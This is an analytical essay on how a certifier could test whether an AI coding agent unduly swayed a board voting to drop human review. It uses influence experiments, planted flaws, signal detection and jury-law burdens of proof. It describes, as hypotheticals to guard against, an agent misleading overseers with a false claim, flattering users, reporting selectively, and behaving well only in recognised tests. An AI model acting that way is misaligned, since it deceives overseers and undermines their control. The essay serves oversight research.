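The certifier can use fewer readers by having each one judge the same proposal twice, first on the neutral file and then on the agent's account. If 25% switch from refusal to approval and 5% switch the other way, the net change is still 20 points, but detecting it takes 57 readers instead of 164. Pairing saves reading time only if people are fairly consistent. If their second answers were unrelated to their first, the certifier would need 84 readers and 168 readings, so there would be no saving. The second reading might also change votes by giving people more time to think, so another group should read two neutral files.

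Pooling real votes over time is slower. A board that takes four major votes a year produces 20 individual votes, so it would need about eight years to reach 164. By then the company would have replaced the agent many times, and the members' standards might have changed too. A certifier could more easily notice a change in standards by including the same old case in every batch, as Zhang and colleagues did with a research idea. Several companies that use the same version of an agent could also pool their results, perhaps through an insurer.

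### Planted flaws

A planted flaw is a known fault that the certifier puts into review material to see whether overseers catch it. If overseers miss a share m of such flaws, the chance that they catch all n flaws in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance of catching 59 out of 59 is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.9%, so a perfect score on 59 flaws supports a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. A claim that the miss rate is below 1% requires a perfect score on 299 flaws at the same confidence, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 4.95%.

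If overseers miss one flaw, the certifier needs 93 flaws instead of 59 to support the same 5% limit on the miss rate. If the 59 flaws are spread across five members, each gets about 12. Catching all 12 would show only that a member's miss rate is below 22%, so one weak reviewer could easily go unnoticed.

Planted flaws mainly test whether the members are paying attention. To measure influence, the certifier has to put the same kinds of flaws into files with and without the agent's account and compare how many the members catch in each. The certifier also has to keep a list of the flaws and remove them all before anyone releases the code.

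The arithmetic assumes that planted flaws resemble the real ones, which they may not, for several reasons:

- A real flaw may leave nothing to notice, as with the untested payment code. Gaube and colleagues point out that error detection depends partly on how detectable the errors are.
- A real flaw may come with a reassuring explanation from the agent, while nobody is defending the planted one.
- Certifiers are likely to plant flaws that they already know how to describe. Fifty-nine versions of the same coding mistake test little more than one skill.
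- Planting makes flaws more common. Someone who finds a fault in every fifth file will probably read more carefully than someone who finds one a year.

The certifier can base planted flaws on real failures that earlier reviewers missed, spread them thinly among the files, and let the agent write its usual account of each file. The certifier also has to count objections to sound files, because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch all 59 planted flaws.

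### Ability and willingness to object

Signal detection theory measures separately how well someone can tell danger from safety and how readily they object. It does this by comparing how often they object to dangerous cases with how often they object to safe ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

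For the board, let H be the hit rate, the share of unsafe proposals to which members object, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of safe proposals to which they object. Z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that Z(50%) is 0 and Z(80%) is about 0.84. The two measures are

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

A higher d′ means that members are better at telling unsafe proposals from safe ones. A higher c, called the criterion, means that they need stronger evidence before they object. Here are three invented boards:

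| Board | Objects to unsafe proposals | Objects to safe proposals | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a neutral file | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Slower to object | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Less able to tell them apart | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

The second and third boards miss many more unsafe proposals than the first, but they need different remedies. Members of the second board can still tell good proposals from bad ones nearly as well as before, so training them to spot faults would probably achieve little. The certifier should look for whatever made them reluctant to object, such as an overconfident summary or a manager's impatience. Members of the third board have lost much of their ability to tell good proposals from bad. The agent's account may have left out the relevant evidence, or the members may have stopped reading the account.

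Accuracy alone would hide the second board's problem. If 80 out of 100 proposals are safe, the second board judges more proposals correctly than the first (86 versus 80) but also lets through more unsafe ones (10 versus 4).

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a shift of this general kind in an experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, while others had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But participants who received a recommendation needed less evidence to accept that the theme was present, and their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone.

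Another group could explore the AI's evidence without seeing a recommendation. Their criterion did not differ significantly from that of people working alone, but they took longer than those who received only a recommendation, averaging 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but not a different criterion. Word puzzles are very different from code review, and none of the participants were professional overseers. Still, the result gives some support to withholding the agent's recommendation while members study the evidence.

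### When objecting less is reasonable

A change in c is not necessarily a mistake. In standard signal detection theory, the best criterion depends on how common unsafe proposals are and what each kind of mistake costs:

best c = (1/d′) × ln[(P(safe) / P(unsafe)) × (cost of a wrong refusal / cost of a wrong approval)].

Suppose again that 80% of proposals are safe. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the best c is ln(4) / 1.64 ≈ 0.84, almost exactly where the second board ended up. If a wrong approval is four times as harmful as a wrong refusal, the best c is 0, which is where the first board was. Whether the shift is an improvement or dangerous therefore depends on how harmful each mistake is to the company.

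Reliable advice should also change how readily people object. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person working with a warning system does best with two criteria, one for when the system gives a warning and one for when it does not. Members who object less after a dependable all-clear are using the information sensibly. The company should therefore write down, before the test, how serious the two mistakes are relative to each other, and the certifier has to find out how often the agent's all-clears are right.

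All of this requires cases where the certifier knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that such answers are available for many oversight decisions. For instance, the provider of a hiring system might set minimum selection rates for minority groups, and it is unclear whether an overseer elsewhere would have to accept that standard of fairness. Without an agreed unbiased outcome, it is hard to establish that automation bias unduly influenced a decision, and they conclude that expert testimony seems to be the only workable proof for now. This is a fair objection to d′ and planted flaws, but it seems too pessimistic about influence in general, because random leans and second panels can show that an AI moved people without establishing which answer was right.

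### Tracing reasons back to the agent's wording

A certifier can also look for the agent's influence in the reasons members write for their votes. The certifier lists each reason, then searches for it in the neutral file, the member's sealed first view, the agent's account and the exposure record. If a reason appears only in the agent's account, and the member adopted it after reading that account, it probably came from there.

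Some matches will be coincidental, since two engineers who describe the same failed test will use many of the same words. The certifier can estimate how many by having the agent write a second account that the member never sees. If 12 of 20 reasons match the account the member read and 5 match the unseen account, coincidence would explain about 5 of the 12 matches, leaving about 7. Random leans are especially useful here because the unseen account can argue for the opposite option.

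Even when a match is certain, it shows only where a reason came from. The agent may have supplied a true and relevant fact, or the member may have already decided and borrowed a convenient sentence to explain the decision. A member can also adopt the agent's argument in their own words, or draft their reasons with the same model and pick up its wording without its argument. It helps to know what the member thought beforehand. In Anthropic's trial, according to KIberblick, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one in more than three-quarters of the decisions, so there was often no earlier view to compare.

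Text also gives little sign of what an agent failed to do. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, coded all 17,930 conversation turns from a trial of an AI agent that helped people reflect on their careers. The agent followed rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on the length of its replies. It was told not to flatter people but praised them in half of its turns, and it almost never challenged them gently, as it was also told to do. A search for suspicious phrases would find the praise but not the missing challenges.

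Harari also linked the conversations to later surveys. People who used the agent ended up more doubtful about their career plans than those who answered the same questions in a written survey, and the people the agent pressed hardest to decide ended up the most doubtful. The pressure may have caused the doubt, but the agent asked again when people hesitated, so those who were already doubtful would have been pressed more. Linking transcripts to outcomes can suggest what to test next, but showing what influenced people usually requires random assignment.

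Automated judges could search long transcripts faster, but in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), the judges missed slanted advice when they could not see the source documents.

### Checklists or experiments

These tests take time and skill, so companies will be tempted to use a checklist instead. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) considers this choice for the EU AI Act. A checklist might ask whether overseers have heard about automation bias, whether they have had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. An auditor can answer these questions easily, but the answers do not show whether anyone would notice a bad output or press the button.

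An experiment would have overseers monitor the system for a set period and record whether they noticed its errors and stepped in. It could also compare different ways of organising their work. But someone has to design and interpret the study properly, and the result may not apply elsewhere. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment, though Langer and colleagues mention system updates and staff changes as possible occasions. Repeating all of it after every update would be unrealistic for a coding agent that changes every few weeks. It seems more practical to rerun a few old cases after each update and repeat the full experiment when those results change.

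Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That makes sense for routine decisions, but a clear pass can also be wrong, so an unclear result should not be the only reason to run an experiment. The EDPS defines effective oversight by its tangible, positive effect on outcomes, which a checklist alone cannot establish. For a decision as important as dropping the human check, the certifier should use a checklist to confirm that the safeguards were in place and an experiment to test whether they worked.

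Whichever method the certifier uses, someone should set the pass mark before seeing the results. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend whatever it did as the best available option. A company could do the same with an experiment by seeing a 20-point effect and then deciding that 25 points was acceptable.

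### A worked result for the board

Suppose the certifier tests the five members in October, before the vote on dropping the human check. They make 20 practice choices with randomly assigned leans. They also judge 32 old code changes, half of which later proved unsafe. Each member judges every change once, giving 160 judgements, half based on the agent's account and half on a neutral file. Finally, the certifier plants 59 flaws in the members' ordinary reviews. These are the invented results:

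| Test | What happened | Estimate, with 95% range or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random leans | Members chose the agent's side 16 times out of 20 | Effect of 60 points (13 to 89) |
| Agent's account or neutral file | They approved 58 of 80 with the account and 40 of 80 with the file | Effect of 22.5 points (8 to 37) |
| Planted flaws | They caught 58 of 59 | Miss rate below 8% |
| Signal detection | With the account, they objected to 20 of 40 unsafe changes and 2 of 40 safe ones; with the file, to 32 and 8 | c higher by 0.82 (0.3 to 1.3); d′ lower by 0.04 (1.0 lower to 0.9 higher) |

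The ranges are approximate and assume that the judgements are independent, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater. The 60-point difference is between two opposed agents on choices with no right answer, while the 22.5-point difference is between the real agent's account and a neutral file, so the two results do not conflict. Half the changes in the set that produced the 22.5-point difference were unsafe. If only 20% had been unsafe, the same error rates would have given approval rates of 86% and 68%, a difference of 18 points.

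Members were clearly less willing to object after reading the agent's account. It is much less certain that they kept their ability to tell good changes from bad. The two estimates of d′ are almost identical, but 160 judgements are too few to rule out a large loss. The results for the planted flaws are misleadingly good, probably because those flaws were too easy to spot. Members caught nearly all of them but, after reading the agent's account, objected to only half of the changes that had actually proved unsafe.

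The certifier can then use these rates to estimate how a majority would vote. If members voted independently, a board with neutral files would approve about 6% of unsafe proposals and 94% of safe ones. A board with the agent's accounts would approve 50% of unsafe proposals and 99.9% of safe ones. If an outsider thought a proposal was 80% likely to be safe, approval by the first board would raise that to 98.5%, while approval by the second would raise it to only 89%. Both figures are probably too high, because real members do not vote independently.

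In their sealed first views on 11 November, two members wanted to approve the proposal and three to refuse it. On 20 November, all five approved it. The count alone proves little, because three switches would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, and the members had also read the best case on each side by then. But all three who switched gave the same reason, that every failure was on a server the company was about to retire, and this claim appeared only in the agent's account. Without their votes, the proposal would have had only two of the three approvals it needed. The certifier should therefore check the server logs to see whether the claim was true.

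## Ruling on a doubtful approval and wording the certificate

Three of the five board members changed their minds because the agent said that every failure was on a server the company was about to retire. If the server logs confirm this, the agent told the members something true and relevant. If the logs show that some failures were on a server the company is keeping, the agent misled them. But the log entries for some failures might not name a server, and the agent's developer might have the only fuller record. The certifier would then have to rule without knowing whether the claim was true, so the result would depend on who has to prove what.

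### Who has to prove what

In union elections, whoever objects to the result has the burden of proof. Under the same rule, a customer who challenged the board's vote would need facts that raise a reasonable doubt about it. Five incomplete log entries are weak evidence, so the approval would probably stand.

American courts are stricter about contact with jurors, under a rule from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Remmer v. United States* (1954). During a tax evasion trial, someone told a juror, who later became the foreman, that he could profit from a verdict for the defendant. The juror reported the remark to the judge, who consulted the prosecutors, and the FBI investigated. The judge and prosecutors apparently decided it was a joke. The defendant learned about the remark from the newspapers after the jury had convicted him.

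The Supreme Court held that judges must presume harm from any private contact with a juror about the case, direct or indirect, unless it follows the trial court's known rules and both sides know about it. The government can rebut the presumption but has a heavy burden. The Court ordered a hearing with all parties present, and a new trial only if the hearing found harm.

Under a similar rule, the board's logged question channel would raise no presumption, because everyone knows about it. The claim an engineer made to Member B at lunch on 4 November would raise one. The company could probably rebut that presumption if B still wanted to refuse a week later. The claim about the retiring server is harder to classify, because it reached the members by a permitted route. The company would have to specify in its rules beforehand that a false or uncheckable claim also counts as a breach.

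The strictest rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). Prosecutors can force a witness to give self-incriminating testimony if they are barred from using it, or anything it leads them to, against that witness. If they later prosecute the witness, denying that the testimony helped them isn't enough, and they must prove that their evidence came from a legitimate source "wholly independent" of it.

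For the board, this would mean showing that at least three members would have approved on evidence independent of the agent. Only two favored approval in their sealed first views, so the approval would fail even if the agent's claim was true. This standard is too strict for ordinary decisions, because boards should be able to learn from true claims. It makes more sense if there is already reason to think that the agent deceives people.

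For a decision like the board's, the juror rule seems the best starting point, and the company that wants to rely on the approval should bear the burden. In *Haley v. Blue Ridge Transfer Co Incorporated* (1986), an appeals court applied the presumption in a civil case, where the side defending the verdict had to rebut it. In *Enrique Godoy v. Marion Spearman* (2017), another appeals court corrected a state court for treating the presumption as rebutted because the defendant's evidence had not proved harm. A certifier would make the same mistake by passing an approval because nobody had shown that an improper contact mattered.

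Courts disagree about how far the juror rule reaches. Helgason's *Opening Pandora's Jury Box* explains that some courts read two later Supreme Court opinions as removing the presumption. According to Moore's *It's Alive! (Or Is It?)*, one of those opinions said the ultimate question was whether the intrusion affected the jury's deliberations and so its verdict. *United States of America v. Michael Vernon Dutkel* (1999) kept the full presumption for jury tampering but accepted less scrutiny of ordinary contacts. The dispute continues, and in a petition to the Supreme Court, Brown (2026) argued that an appeals court had wrongly made a defendant prove harm after a prosecution witness's friend vouched for the witness to several jurors.

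The distinction between tampering and ordinary contact would suit the board. The certifier should presume harm if the agent deliberately bypassed the question channel, but if a colleague repeated one of the agent's claims over lunch, the certifier could ask whether that affected the approval.

The standard of proof can matter more than who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the certifier thinks there is a 30% chance that a breach changed the outcome. If the standard is "more likely than not", the approval stands whether an objector has to show that the outcome changed or the company has to show that it didn't. The approval fails if the company has to show with 90% confidence that the outcome didn't change.

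### When the developer holds the records

Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented from the 1972 ruling partly because only the prosecutors could trace how they had found their evidence. The government could therefore meet its burden "by mere assertion" if the witness had no evidence to rebut it. He added that even an honest prosecutor could not be sure that none of hundreds of employees had used the testimony.

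The agent's developer is in a similar position, because it may hold the full activity logs, the training records and the results of internal tests. If objectors bear the burden of proof, the developer benefits from keeping poor records or withholding good ones. The juror rule helps only once someone discovers the improper contact. The independent-source rule rightly puts the burden on the developer, but the developer could try to meet it by simply stating that its agent did nothing improper.

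Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, and that disputes go to arbitration. In the board's case, the certifier would assume that the five unclear failures were on the server the company is keeping. The software company chose the developer and could have made access a condition of the contract, so the inference seems fair even though the software company isn't withholding the record. The inference should be weaker if the record never existed or if privacy law prevents the developer from sharing it.

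A signed statement from the developer is a poor substitute for the record. The main international standard for this kind of work is *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It requires practitioners to obtain written statements and to consider whether the people making them can be expected to know the facts. A manager probably can't know everything an agent did over several months. The standard also requires practitioners to turn down work if the client's restrictions would prevent them from reaching a conclusion, so the certifier should agree on access to the developer's records before taking the job.

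### Whether a breach could have mattered

A breach is material if it could have changed the decision. The board needs three votes to approve. If a members approve and k of those votes depend on the affected evidence, the approval stands without that evidence when

a − k ≥ 3.

A three-to-two approval cannot lose any votes, while a five-to-nothing approval can lose two:

| What the certifier knows | 3–2 approval | 5–0 approval |
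|---|---|---|
| One approving vote depended on the evidence | Falls | Stands |
| Three approving votes depended on it | Falls | Falls |
| Each approving vote had a separate 20% chance of depending on it | 49% chance of falling | 6% chance of falling |
| There was a 20% chance that all the approving votes depended on it, and otherwise none did | 20% chance of falling | 20% chance of falling |

A unanimous vote is much safer than a narrow one if the members relied on different evidence, but no safer if they all relied on the same document. A certifier should therefore check what the members relied on before being reassured by the margin.

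The number of members exposed also matters, but only when considered with how they voted. If the agent gave a false reassurance to one member, who voted no anyway, that exposure did not directly help the proposal. The certifier can check this because the votes are signed. The NLRB cannot check how individual employees voted, so when its officials disrupt polling hours, it asks whether the employees who may have lost their chance to vote were numerous enough to affect the result. An exposed member may also have repeated the reassurance to the others on 20 November. Comparing the votes from before and after the discussion would help show whether it spread.

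In the board's case, the approval fails without the votes of the three members who relied on the agent's claim. Their sealed first views are better evidence of how they would have voted without that claim than anything they might say now. Those views are not conclusive, because the members also read an engineer's best case for dropping the check, which might have persuaded them on its own. But none of them gave it as a reason, and the company has the burden of proof.

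### Five possible rulings

| Ruling | When it fits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Certify | The company followed the rules, or any breach was immaterial | The certifier found nothing because it could see very little |
| Certify with limits | A known gap affects a small part of the evidence | The gap affects the votes that decided the outcome, or readers never see the limits |
| Narrow the approval | The affected evidence concerns one part of the agent's work | The parts depend on each other |
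| Rerun with new overseers | The old members cannot forget what they read, and other qualified people are available | The new members get the same misleading file, or the company keeps trying until a board approves |
| Refuse | A breach decided the vote, or the evidence is too thin | The company ignores the refusal or finds a more lenient certifier |

The company could narrow the approval by dropping the human check for all changes except those that affect the server it is keeping. The certifier can suggest this, but the board has to vote on it. Otherwise the certifier would be certifying a decision it helped make. Narrowing is also risky with software, because a change to a shared component can affect code that the exception was meant to protect.

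A rerun needs different people as well as a corrected file. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking that an appeal leads to re-examination by a different judge. The company should also set a maximum number of reruns in advance. If each new board has a 6% chance of approving an unsafe proposal, the chance that at least one of three boards approves it is 1 − 0.94³ ≈ 17%. An engineer should keep reading the agent's changes until the matter is settled.

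A certifier who refuses to certify an approval has to say whether they found a serious problem or could not get enough evidence to reach a conclusion. Under the IAASB standard, the first is an adverse conclusion and the second is a disclaimer. In less serious cases, the practitioner can give a qualified conclusion, which approves everything "except for" the matter it describes.

### How sure the certifier has to be

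The same standard has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, practitioners do enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and they state positively that the company followed the rules. For limited assurance, they do less work and accept more risk, and they state the conclusion in negative form, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company broke the rules.

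According to *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, from the English accountancy body ICAEW, practitioners use the same materiality threshold at both levels of assurance. Limited assurance therefore does not excuse larger breaches, but it is more likely to miss serious ones. Suppose one approval in ten has a serious hidden breach, and limited-assurance work finds 60% of these while reasonable-assurance work finds 95%. About 4.3% of the approvals that pass limited-assurance work would still have a serious breach, compared with 0.6% of those that pass reasonable-assurance work.

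A certifier who had examined almost nothing could also truthfully write that nothing came to its attention. The standard therefore requires a summary of the work done and a meaningful level of assurance. It also prohibits practitioners from agreeing to a change in terms without a reasonable justification, so the certifier should refuse if the company asks to switch to limited assurance after hearing bad news. Even after a justified change, the certifier could not ignore evidence it already had.

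Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies:

| Level | Length of audit | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| 2. Moderate | At least several months | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the sample |
| 3. High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring systems |
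| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of evading checks |

In January 2026 they thought the first level could be achieved immediately and the second by the middle of the year. The other two might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

These audits cover a company's safety and security as a whole, so they would be far too expensive for one board vote. The levels are still useful because they make explicit how far the auditor trusts the company. At the first level, auditors mostly take its statements at face value. At the second, they rely mainly on direct evidence but assume the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the fourth is designed for a company determined to cheat. The board's certifier has to decide separately how far to trust the company and how far to trust the agent. It might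 accept the company's word about who attended a meeting but check every important claim by the agent against logs the agent could not change.

### A certificate for the board

The IAASB standard allows separate conclusions at different levels of assurance. This suits the board, because it is easier to establish that the company followed its rules than to establish what moved the members. If the logs confirm the agent's claim, the certificate might read:

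> This certificate concerns the vote on 20 November 2026 by five board members to let version 7 of the coding agent merge changes without human review. We examined the vote and the agent's contact with members from 2 to 20 November. We applied the rules that the company adopted on 2 November, which allow the agent to inform and persuade members through permitted channels. Under these rules, a serious breach spoils the approval unless the company shows that it did no harm. We compared the exposure record with company logs, interviewed all five members, and found one contact outside the permitted channels. The member involved still wanted to refuse a week later, and we judge that the contact did no harm. Two members wanted to approve before reading the agent's account, and all five later did. The three who changed their minds relied on the agent's claim that all 14 failures were on a server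 due to retire. We confirmed this claim in the server logs. In practice tests in October, members approved 58 of 80 cases with the agent's account and 40 of 80 with a neutral file. The agent did influence the vote, but in our opinion the vote followed the rules in all material respects (reasonable assurance). Nothing came to our attention to indicate that a false claim by the agent decided the vote (limited assurance). This second conclusion rests on less work and gives substantially less assurance. We did not examine the agent's influence before 2 November, unrecorded conversations, or the developer's training records, and we did not assess whether the agent's changes are safe. This certificate applies only to version 7 with its present permissions and lapses if either changes.

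In October, members objected to fewer unsafe changes after reading the agent's account. Some certifiers might refuse for that reason, but the result doesn't measure the account's effect on the November vote. Members saw either the account or the neutral file in October, while in November they read both, along with the best case on each side. The October result is still a warning that the account can influence these members, and the certifier should refuse if it exceeded a maximum effect the company had agreed to beforehand.

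The last line follows Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that audit conclusions lapse when the conditions behind them change. If the developer updates the agent, the members' votes on 20 November will still have been freely cast, but they were about the earlier version.

If the logs place five of the failures on a server the company is keeping, the certifier would write something quite different:

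> **Refusal to certify the approval of 20 November 2026**
>
> We examined the same vote under the same rules. The agent told members that all 14 failures were on a server due to retire. According to the server logs, five were on a server the company is keeping. Three members who had wanted to refuse gave the agent's claim as their reason for approving. Without their votes, the proposal would have had only two of the three it needed. The company has not shown that they would have approved anyway, so the approval does not meet the standard. We do not conclude that the agent meant to mislead anyone, or that its changes are unsafe. We recommend that an engineer continue to review every change and that five new members vote once on a corrected file.

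If the logs are inconclusive, the certifier would normally disclaim a conclusion and name the missing record. If the developer has the record and withholds it without good reason, the certifier draws the adverse inference and issues the second document, citing the withholding as an added reason.

### Who checks the certifier

The agent or another AI system could also influence the certifier. A second certifier could check the first, but someone would then have to check the second, and so on without end.

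In practice, the checking can stop once the remaining risk is small enough. Extra certifiers add little if they all read the same AI-written digest of the records. It is better to have one certifier work from the original logs and a second repeat a sample of that work from the same logs. The certifier's task is also easier than the board's in one respect, because the certifier can settle many of its questions, such as which server failed, by looking them up.

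Checking can also influence the overseers. In the 1954 jury case, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that sending an FBI agent to investigate a juror during a trial was bound to affect the juror. Certifiers should therefore interview board members after the vote and tell them beforehand to expect this.

### Whether any approval would survive

Rules that void a decision for any breach could void most decisions. Suppose a decision has to meet 20 conditions, and a company meets each one independently 95% of the time. Only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of its decisions would have no breach. If one breach in ten is material, however, 0.995²⁰ ≈ 90% would have no material breach. The materiality test is therefore the main thing that keeps the rules usable.

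Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents often ask their own users for permission, which makes the user an overseer as well. Almost all of these routine approvals would still fail the independent-source rule, because the user usually knows only what the agent has shown them. Only the company's rule about which actions need permission would be worth certifying.

In his dissent, Marshall argued that a rule that applies before an interrogation can be very demanding, because prosecutors can calmly decide whether to compel the testimony and accept the consequences, whereas a rule that applies afterwards may overturn many otherwise valid convictions because of a police officer's hasty mistake. Certifiers could likewise be strict with companies that agreed to the rules before a vote, and more forgiving about votes held before anyone had written such rules.

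### False comfort

A certificate could make people less careful. Customers may see only that the company has one and assume that its software is safe. *Just AI Governance* recommends looking at how often reviewers reject outputs, why, and how long they take. This information still needs interpretation. A low number of complaints also needs interpretation, because people may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences.

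Companies could also choose which decisions to certify. Brundage and colleagues warn about audits that cover a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere. The software company could run one exemplary vote, publish the certificate and make its other decisions carelessly. A public register of certificates, refusals and abandoned attempts would help, as would a list of the company's similar uncertified decisions.

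Under the IAASB standard, if the law prescribes wording that readers might misunderstand and no explanation could fix this, practitioners should decline the work unless the law requires them to do it. Clear wording only helps people who read it, so certifiers should be equally strict about marketing and forbid companies from advertising a certificate as "free from AI influence". Some people would probably still be falsely reassured. Certification is worthwhile only if it improves decisions enough to outweigh this, and nobody has measured either effect.

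### An AI that leaves no trace

An AI system more capable than all its reviewers might influence them in ways none of them could detect. Agents already make some kinds of influence harder to see. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* points out that agents can run many plausible analyses quickly and cheaply, which makes selective reporting easier to do and harder to notice.

A certifier's findings also depend on which parts of the agent's work they examine. A reviewer who checked only Claude Code's estimates in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* would have missed the slant in its verdicts. The certifier should therefore state on the certificate whether they tested the agent's choice of methods, its calculations or its written conclusions.

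Random assignment is a partial answer, because it can reveal influence that people do not report, as it did for Herdağdelen and colleagues. But the test works only if the agent behaves the same way in practice cases and real votes. A more capable agent might recognise a practice case and argue fairly until the real vote.

Against such an agent, the certifier would have to fall back on the independent-source rule and count only votes that members had sealed before seeing the agent's account. Even those votes would be doubtful if the agent had helped write the test software or had spent months shaping what members expected of it. In either case, the certifier should disclaim a conclusion, even if no test found any influence.
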